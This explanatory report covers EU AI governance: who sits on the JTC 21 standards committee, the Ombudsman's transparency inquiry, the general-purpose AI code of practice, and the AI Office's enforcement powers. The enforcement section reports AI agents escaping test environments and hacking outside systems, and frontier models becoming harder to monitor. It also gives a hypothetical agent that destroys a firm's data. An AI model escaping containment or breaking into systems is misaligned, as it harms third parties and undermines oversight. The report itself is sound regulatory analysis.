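In the European Union, the argument over who sits on standards committees is mainly about how many people a few large companies can send, and less about which companies to exclude. It centres on JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write standards for AI. Companies join it much as they join SC 42, through national standards bodies that do not examine their safety record. JTC 21 writes its most important standards at the European Commission's request, to support the AI Act, whereas SC 42's members cannot know whether legislators will ever use their drafts.

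### From draft to presumption of conformity

The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. The request covers the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, schools and courts. The subjects include risk management, training data, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The Commission did not ask ETSI, the third European standards organisation, to take part. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes this to a view in the EU that American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence in ETSI.

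JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies then vote on it. After CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

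EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin of 2 December. A company can comply with the Act without following the standard, but it must then interpret the law's general wording itself and defend that interpretation if an authority disagrees. For most high-risk systems, the company also carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside body involved, so the standard is the most detailed description of what it has to check.

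Harmonised standards used to cover matters such as whether toys catch fire. The AI Act also uses them to protect fundamental rights, which two French academics, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, describe as a first. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the standards organisations therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. If recruitment software rejects qualified women slightly more often than qualified men, an engineer can measure the difference, but engineering training does not cover how large a difference is acceptable. The committee makes that choice if it sets a limit in the standard. If the standard only lists steps for finding and reducing bias, the choice passes to the company, which can follow every step and still sell a discriminatory product.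 In both cases, the committee's membership matters to people outside the industry.

### One employer in several delegations

A company with offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich can join the Irish, French and German standards bodies, and each body can send one of the company's employees to JTC 21. A small firm with a single office in Germany can join only DIN, the German body. Membership fees do little to deter a multinational. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Another participant, who remained anonymous, recalled a meeting in which people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

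Others in the meeting may not notice, because participants are introduced only by name and country. The committee's online platform also lists each expert's affiliation only as the national body that appointed them, according to the European Commission.

Consultants' interests are even harder to identify, because consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee in early 2025. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believed that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. The organisation names no client or contract, so this remains an allegation, but the lack of declarations also makes it very hard to disprove. A consultancy may also take part for its own benefit. If it sells advice on complying with the AI Act, it gains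 from knowing the standards early, and perhaps from the standards being complicated.

The committee's confidentiality rules discourage members from filling these gaps themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as barring participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation. But the full clause, which the European Commission reproduces, applies only when a participant uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. One participant from a non-profit still understood the rules to forbid any discussion of who was on the committee.

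### Working groups and national votes

Sending more people helps a company most in the working groups, which settle the text by consensus, as at ISO. The convenor judges whether there is agreement, and five colleagues from five countries can make their employer's position look widely shared. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy on the subject, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

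The later vote belongs to the national bodies, so the company has to win the argument again in each country's mirror committee. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three countries whose standards bodies publish the membership of these committees:

- In France, industry made up more than half of the committee, academics and researchers 18% and civil society 4%.
- In the United Kingdom, whose standards body still belongs to the European system, over half of the 89 members came from industry and two from civil society.
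- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

Consumer groups and trade unions that take part at European level have no vote. They can influence a draft in the working group, but national delegations can then reject it.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of the delegations. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position agreed at home, so Microsoft cannot use the post to cast a country's vote as it likes. But the head can still judge when to ask a question or how firmly to press a point. Microsoft also hosted the committee's plenary meeting in Dublin in February 2024, together with the Irish standards body, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answers a question about a possible conflict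 of interest in Dublin by explaining that national bodies take turns to host and choose the venue. The next plenary was at a university in Bath. Leading a delegation probably gives a company more influence than hosting a meeting.

Some of JTC 21's text comes from ISO and IEC. More than a third of the standards it was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC documents. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those documents, and six of the editors worked for companies. European consumer and union bodies have no automatic place at the international level. Those that obtain one, as the European Trade Union Confederation has at SC 42, must find people for two committees. A dispute over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission considered unsuitable for the Act, also delayed work on quality management for over a year.

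### Two counts of the membership

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Two attempts to establish whom they represent appear to give opposite answers.

| | Online search, published January 2025 | Committee questionnaire, launched March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A campaign group | The committee's own task group on inclusiveness |
| Method | LinkedIn profiles and posts, plus other online material such as speaker biographies | Experts' answers on nationality, gender and the interests they represent |
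| People covered | 143, when more than 200 were registered | No public figure |
| Response rate | Not applicable | No public figure |
| Consultants | A separate category, added to companies for the main finding | No public explanation |
| Result | 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half |

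Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the people it had identified. The European Commission reported the questionnaire's result to the Ombudsman in February 2026 without giving percentages, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login.

The results may contradict each other less than they seem to. The four categories in the online count cover 114 of the 143 people, which leaves 29 in none of them. If all 29 worked for public authorities or other bodies outside industry, 65 people, or 45%, would have no obvious link to a company or consultancy. Moving seven of the 24 consultants into the "independent" category would then make that group a majority. A self-employed consultant might reasonably choose that category even if a software company pays for her time. Nobody can tell from the published information whether this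 happened.

The online count also missed many of the committee's experts, 57 if the committee had exactly 200. Industry's share, including consultants, would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did. Some kinds of expert may advertise their membership more than others, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect this. Consultants can use membership to attract clients, while a large company may prefer its staff to keep quiet. The questionnaire has a similar weakness, since experts who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to fill it in.

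The European Commission's account changed between the two counts. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. Thirteen months later it cited the questionnaire as evidence of a non-industry majority, but said in the same reply that it held no official statistics. The membership, the definition of industry, or both could have changed in the meantime.

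Even a perfect count of the experts would not show how much influence each one has, because an expert who never attends counts the same as one who writes half the text. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. To measure influence, researchers would need to know who came to the meetings, who paid them and whose comments changed the draft. The minutes could show at least who came.

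### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the working group on quality and risk management, and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission refused the request on 28 August, saying that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. The Commission says Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked it to reconsider but did not.

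The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier of crushed stone, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, and described the Commission's role as "detailed monitoring" of the work. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing four standards, mostly on toy safety, that two non-profits wanted to access for free. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if harmonised standards are law, the process of writing them must be open too, and the Commission must make sure that it is.

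The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. One of her questions was how that statement could be consistent with the monitoring described in *James Elliott*.

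In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process from the request to the finished standard. It had seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have helped smaller companies and civil society participate.

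The Commission conceded much less on transparency. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to drafts, let alone to agendas and minutes. It also said it had to refuse access because publishing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This second argument is easier to accept for drafts than for minutes. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so a free draft might replace a purchase, but reading who attended a meeting would deter few customers from buying.

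The law on access covers documents that an institution holds, and it is also debatable whether the European Commission holds the minutes. In 2025 the Commission said that the committee uploads them to its platform after each meeting, with the names of those present. According to the 2026 reply, five AI Office officials can open the committee's folders there, but that may not count as holding the files, because the platform belongs to another organisation.

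Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness. But her letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), said that important questions about transparency remained. She pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The judgment therefore does not settle the matter for either side. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

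The outcome came on 27 November 2026, when Anjinho called on the Commission to take the matter up with the organisations that develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force an EU institution to act, and CEN and CENELEC control the documents, so any change depends on both the Commission and the standards organisations. By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 is now part of EU law because it has been cited, and the public has a right to read it. If the Commission's arguments for withholding the minutes were accepted, the public still could not learn who helped to write the standard.

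### Rules like those for expert groups

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules for standards committees modelled on those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission would publish the affiliations of the committees' experts, make consultants declare their interests and clients, and do more to balance the membership. The public could read minutes and working documents.

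The European Commission objected that experts in these groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it is not a reason to avoid publishing affiliations. An engineer could disclose that she works for Microsoft and continue drafting. The expert-group rules already allow organisations to openly represent their own interests, and require the strict declarations only from individuals appointed in a personal capacity.

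The Commission also defended industry's large role, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Both points are true and justify giving company engineers a place on the committee, but they don't explain why the public should not know who employs those engineers. They are also less persuasive as a reason for industry to have the most influence over how much bias is acceptable, because a discrimination lawyer or a trade unionist may know more about that than an engineer.

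Disclosure has some drawbacks. The Commission has cited data protection, and said that it would have to assess how publication would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Consultants may owe their clients confidentiality, and some would leave rather than name them. CEN and CENELEC could intrude less by publishing the names of employers but not individuals, which would still reveal that one company had experts in seven delegations. The published membership of the French, British and Dutch committees suggests that disclosure is workable, at least at national level.

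CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the Commission regards their structure and procedures as internal matters. But it already attaches conditions to its requests, such as the six-monthly reports on participation. In its next request, it could try to require them to publish participants' affiliations, if EU law gives it that power.

### What the Commission checks before citation

The Commission has often hired outside consultants to assess draft standards for other laws. One was Ernst & Young, which also has people on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. Two AI Office units will do this instead, with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

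They will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission, a standard must be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It should include tests that others can reproduce and avoid interpreting the Act's legal requirements. The last condition is difficult to meet in this field because a standard that sets an acceptable level of bias comes close to interpreting the Act, but leaving the level out may give the company too much discretion.

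The Commission tested the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then in progress. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. Reviewing early gave the committee a chance to correct these problems before the final assessment. It also means that officials may eventually judge drafts they have spent years helping to shape, which could make them reluctant to reject one.

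If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can refuse to cite it. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own common specifications as a substitute, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical substance as long as the drafting followed EU procedure and the content matches the legal requirements. A committee can often choose between a stricter and a looser version that both satisfy the Act. If the looser one wins because its supporters sent more people, the Commission's checks may not reveal it.

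### Funding, speed and delay

To make participation less one-sided, the EU funds four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise struggle to afford it. According to the European Commission, the average annual grants are €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers their standards work on every subject, from toys to machinery. Separate grants help individual experts and other civil society groups.

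The funding has had some effect. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, one of the funded bodies, convenes the group responsible for risk management and quality management, and did so while EN 18286 was being developed. But small companies also have to comply with the Act, and may want cheaper rules than consumers would. ECOS appears to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

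Grants do not close the gap in experience. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months, in a committee where some people had worked on standards for 20 years. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation described attending meetings and collecting her members' comments as a full-time job.

In October 2025, with several standards running late, CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures for JTC 21. A small group of already active experts could complete the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a separate final vote. A shorter process with fewer meetings takes less time to follow, which helps a union with one specialist. But a small drafting group favours people who can work on standards nearly full time, and dropping the final vote removes a chance for national bodies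 to reject the text produced after the enquiry.

EU legislators also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* lists the AI part of the omnibus among the measures now in force. The first high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply before any harmonised standard was available, which would probably have been hardest on small firms without their own compliance lawyers. However, a longer standards process costs charities more to attend.

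Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. The investigation offers no direct evidence of this. The subject is difficult, and the faults officials found in early 2025 would explain much of the delay even if no one planned it. Whatever the cause, the companies that will have to follow the standards gained more than a year before the high-risk requirements apply.

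On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new general law on standardisation, which still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four, help small firms take part and make the process more transparent. Some standards that EU laws refer to would become free to read. The law would also allow more use of alternatives to harmonised standards. If the Commission wrote more of these alternatives itself, companies would have less reason to send engineers to several national delegations and more reason to lobby the Commission directly. The EU's rules on access to documents apply there from the first draft.

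## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

JTC 21's standards for the AI Act concern high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, helps developers follow these rules while outside bodies write the technical standards, as Torchio and Goodger explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025).

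A company can choose to help write the code and to sign it. Whether or not it does either, it must answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

### Drafting under independent chairs

The AI Office invited applications to join the drafting on 30 July 2024. The call was open to developers of general-purpose models, companies that build on them, trade associations, civil society groups, copyright holders' organisations, academics and independent experts. They applied directly, not through national delegations. Nearly 1,000 participants worked in four groups from September 2024, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

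The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the groups and write the code, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). At JTC 21, by contrast, a company's engineer can write the first draft of a standard. The Commission chose the experts, including Yoshua Bengio, from the applicants for their expertise, and they were to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. Ordinary participants did not have to be impartial, and companies attended openly to defend their own interests. This arrangement resembles the exception medicine makes for experts with a conflict of interest.

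Participants commented on three drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave observers and working group members until 30 March 2025 to send written comments through a survey.

Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Critics objected. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl claimed that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and "weakened the rules around advanced AI", according to Euronews (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati complained in June 2025, when the text was nearly finished, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. By then, the US government had also written to the Commission to object to the code.

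There is a reasonable argument for separate workshops, since a chair has to ask developers whether they can run a certain test before release. But if no critics are in the room, nobody can challenge the answer until the minutes come out. There is stronger evidence that the companies had access than that they got what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta's paper shows what the company wanted, but Meta still disliked the final text enough to reject it.

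The chairs' independence did not guarantee that of the consultancies the Commission hired to support the process. The Commission's tender excluded firms with conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance". This wording left the Commission to judge which interests were serious enough to exclude a firm, so a consultancy with clients in the AI industry was not automatically excluded. In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. They also said that the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

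### Who has signed

To sign the code, a provider of general-purpose models fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. Nobody examines its safety record first. Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first to sign, in August 2025. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names:

- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
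- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

Most of these companies are not at the frontier. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are among the developers not on the list.

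Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

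Kaplan's objection is partly right. The code states that it neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. But it is much more specific than the Act, so a developer that signs gives up some freedom to choose its own method. For example, the Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk without specifying who must test them, while the code normally calls for outside evaluators as well.

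### What a signature changes

Signing the code has less legal effect than complying with a harmonised standard because it brings no presumption of conformity, according to *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025). Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act either, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The AI Office can find that a company has followed the code but still broken the Act.

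This could happen if the code required less than the Act does. A member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman about possible discrepancies between the two, and the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more clarity, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

The European Commission promises that signatories of the code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently, so a signatory that did not help draft the code can still influence how the AI Office interprets it.

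A company that does not sign the code must explain to the AI Office how it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the code and account for the differences, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The guidelines also warn that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters by another route.

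### What signatories must report

All developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, whether or not they have signed the code. The other deadlines below come from the safety and security chapter as published in July 2025.

| What the developer sends to the AI Office | When |
|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the condition for systemic risk | Without delay, and within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will |
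| Its safety framework, unredacted, and any update | Within five business days of confirming the framework or update |
| A model report, covering the risks, tests and safeguards for a particular model | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report |
| First report of a serious incident | Within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
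| Follow-up reports | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of that |

The AI Office sees more detail in these documents than the public does, since developers may remove sensitive information from the versions they publish. But developers write the documents themselves and set the level of risk they consider acceptable, which they must justify to the AI Office.

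The chapter relies mainly on outside evaluation to check the developer's own account. Before release, both the developer's staff and independent evaluators with suitable expertise should test the model. The developer can go without independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. After release, it should give some outside evaluators free access to the model to look for risks that earlier tests missed.

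The second exception may matter a lot because specialist evaluators are scarce. The developer also runs the search for an evaluator, and usually chooses and pays them, so the conflict of interest found among the auditors in Gujarat could arise here too.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Whether the obligation comes from the Act or the code makes little difference to signatories, but a company that has not signed the code could reply that the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and that its own staff had done both.

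Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for a newsletter that criticises AI companies' safety practices, groups the code with two American state laws that require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks. She argues that all three let companies decide what their frameworks contain and check their own compliance. She is largely right about the content, but her description of the checking fits the EU less well, because the code provides for outside evaluators and the AI Office can now demand access to a model. How much difference that makes depends on whether the AI Office uses its powers.

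### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The delay to the high-risk rules did not affect this part of the Act.

During that year, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack capabilities. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

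The powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 allow the Commission to:

1. Request documents and information. Under Article 91 of the Act, a request must give its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. Evaluate a model. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office obtain access to the model and test it.
3. Require changes, such as better safeguards. In serious cases the Commission can restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it from the EU market.
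4. Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office does not have to start by using its powers. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its powers when these are not enough. In the dialogues, officials and developers go through a company's practices. This can get problems fixed sooner than a legal dispute would, but outsiders have little way to tell whether officials pressed hard or settled for too little.

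A shortage of staff may constrain the AI Office more than limits on its legal powers do. The office had over 140 employees, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

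The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcing the code. One member, Bengio, helped write the code. He knows what the drafters intended, but he may be slower than a newcomer to notice its faults.

The AI Office also accepts confidential tips from people who work with AI companies, and complaints from businesses that build on the models. These routes could be important because a missing report is hard for outsiders to notice.

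### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Borak reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some questions concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market.

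It is not entirely clear how binding these first requests were. The Mondaq article describes them as formal and legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. The article does not make this distinction for general-purpose models, for which it treats ignoring a request as grounds for a fine.

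By then the AI Office had a specific reason to ask about security. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. According to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient.

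The Anthropic case also complicates the argument for outside evaluators, who can find dangers that a developer has missed but must also be able to contain the model they are testing. The tests took place with an outside partner, Irregular, where a configuration error gave the model real internet access instead of keeping it in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

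On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In such cases, even a company willing to comply can't meet a reporting duty unless it monitors its agents well enough to notice incidents.

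On 24 November, Anthropic and OpenAI replied to the Commission's requests for information, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company or imposed a fine.

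### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the summer's incidents. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which reported the reply in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this interpretation to lead to legal disputes.

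Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may come from development as well as use. The exemption is weakest if the model that escaped was already on sale, because the test then took place after its release. If the developer had never released the model, the Commission's position would be harder to defend, and the EU's courts would probably have to decide.

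If the companies won, the AI Office would have the least power over a model while its developer is still finding out what it can do. Signatories to the code have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, but that promise could not extend the Act to anything the Act exempts.

Bloomberg noted that a formal investigation could also increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code in full, including by fines and removal from the market if necessary. They warned that the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to develop ways to verify those declarations.

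### An example: a signatory misses a report

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion has signed the code and sells a model in the EU. An agent running on the model breaks into a German manufacturer's network and destroys valuable production data. The developer finds out on 1 March. Under the code, it should send a first report within five days, by 6 March. It sends nothing, and the AI Office learns of the attack from a newspaper on 20 March.

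Officials would probably start with a technical dialogue. If the developer's explanation did not satisfy them, they could use Article 91 to request its logs, its internal messages about the attack and the reason for its silence. They could fine the developer separately for a false or incomplete answer. They could then demand access to the model and test whether it would attack a network again.

If the developer had known about the attack but failed to report it, the Commission could order it to improve its reporting. If the developer could not monitor or control its agents, the Commission would have a stronger case for restricting the model until it could. Removing the developer from the list of signatories would achieve much less, because its legal duties would continue and it could still sell the model.

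Any fine would be for breaking the Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", rather than for missing the code's deadline. But a company that had agreed to five days would struggle to argue that 19 were reasonable. The maximum fine would be 3% of its €20 billion turnover, or €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply. In setting the amount, the Commission would have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company had made under the code. It must also let the company respond before imposing a fine, which the company can then challenge in court.

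If the developer had never signed the code, the AI Office would have the same powers and the maximum fine would be the same. But the company would not have agreed to report within five days, so the Commission would have to show that the delay was undue on the facts of the case. The Commission could cite the code as evidence of good practice, and the company could reply that it had its own reporting procedure. The company might also dispute that the event was reportable, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires certain kinds of serious harm and, unlike the code's timetable, does not specifically mention cybersecurity breaches. That argument would be difficult to make here because data was destroyed, but it would be easier if the agent had broken in without doing damage.

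## The Frontier Model Forum: membership by capability and safety record

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must supply evidence of what it can build and how it manages the risks, whereas it can sign the EU code by emailing a form. The Forum publishes its membership conditions but no procedure for checking members after they join.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It works on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and companies' safety frameworks, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The Forum publishes guidance on these subjects, supports research and runs a channel through which members can warn each other of dangers.

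### The conditions for joining

Outsiders can check some of the evidence that the Frontier Model Forum asks for.

| Condition | What the applicant must provide | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Evidence of the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Test results for released models, but little about unreleased ones |
| Acknowledgement of risk | A public statement that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society | The statement itself |
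| Guidelines | Published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks | The text, but not whether staff follow it |
| Safety reviews | Evidence of reviews throughout a model's life that may delay or suspend its deployment | Only the delays that become public |
| Outside research | Evidence of support for safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society | Published studies and grants, but seldom the terms of an evaluator's access |
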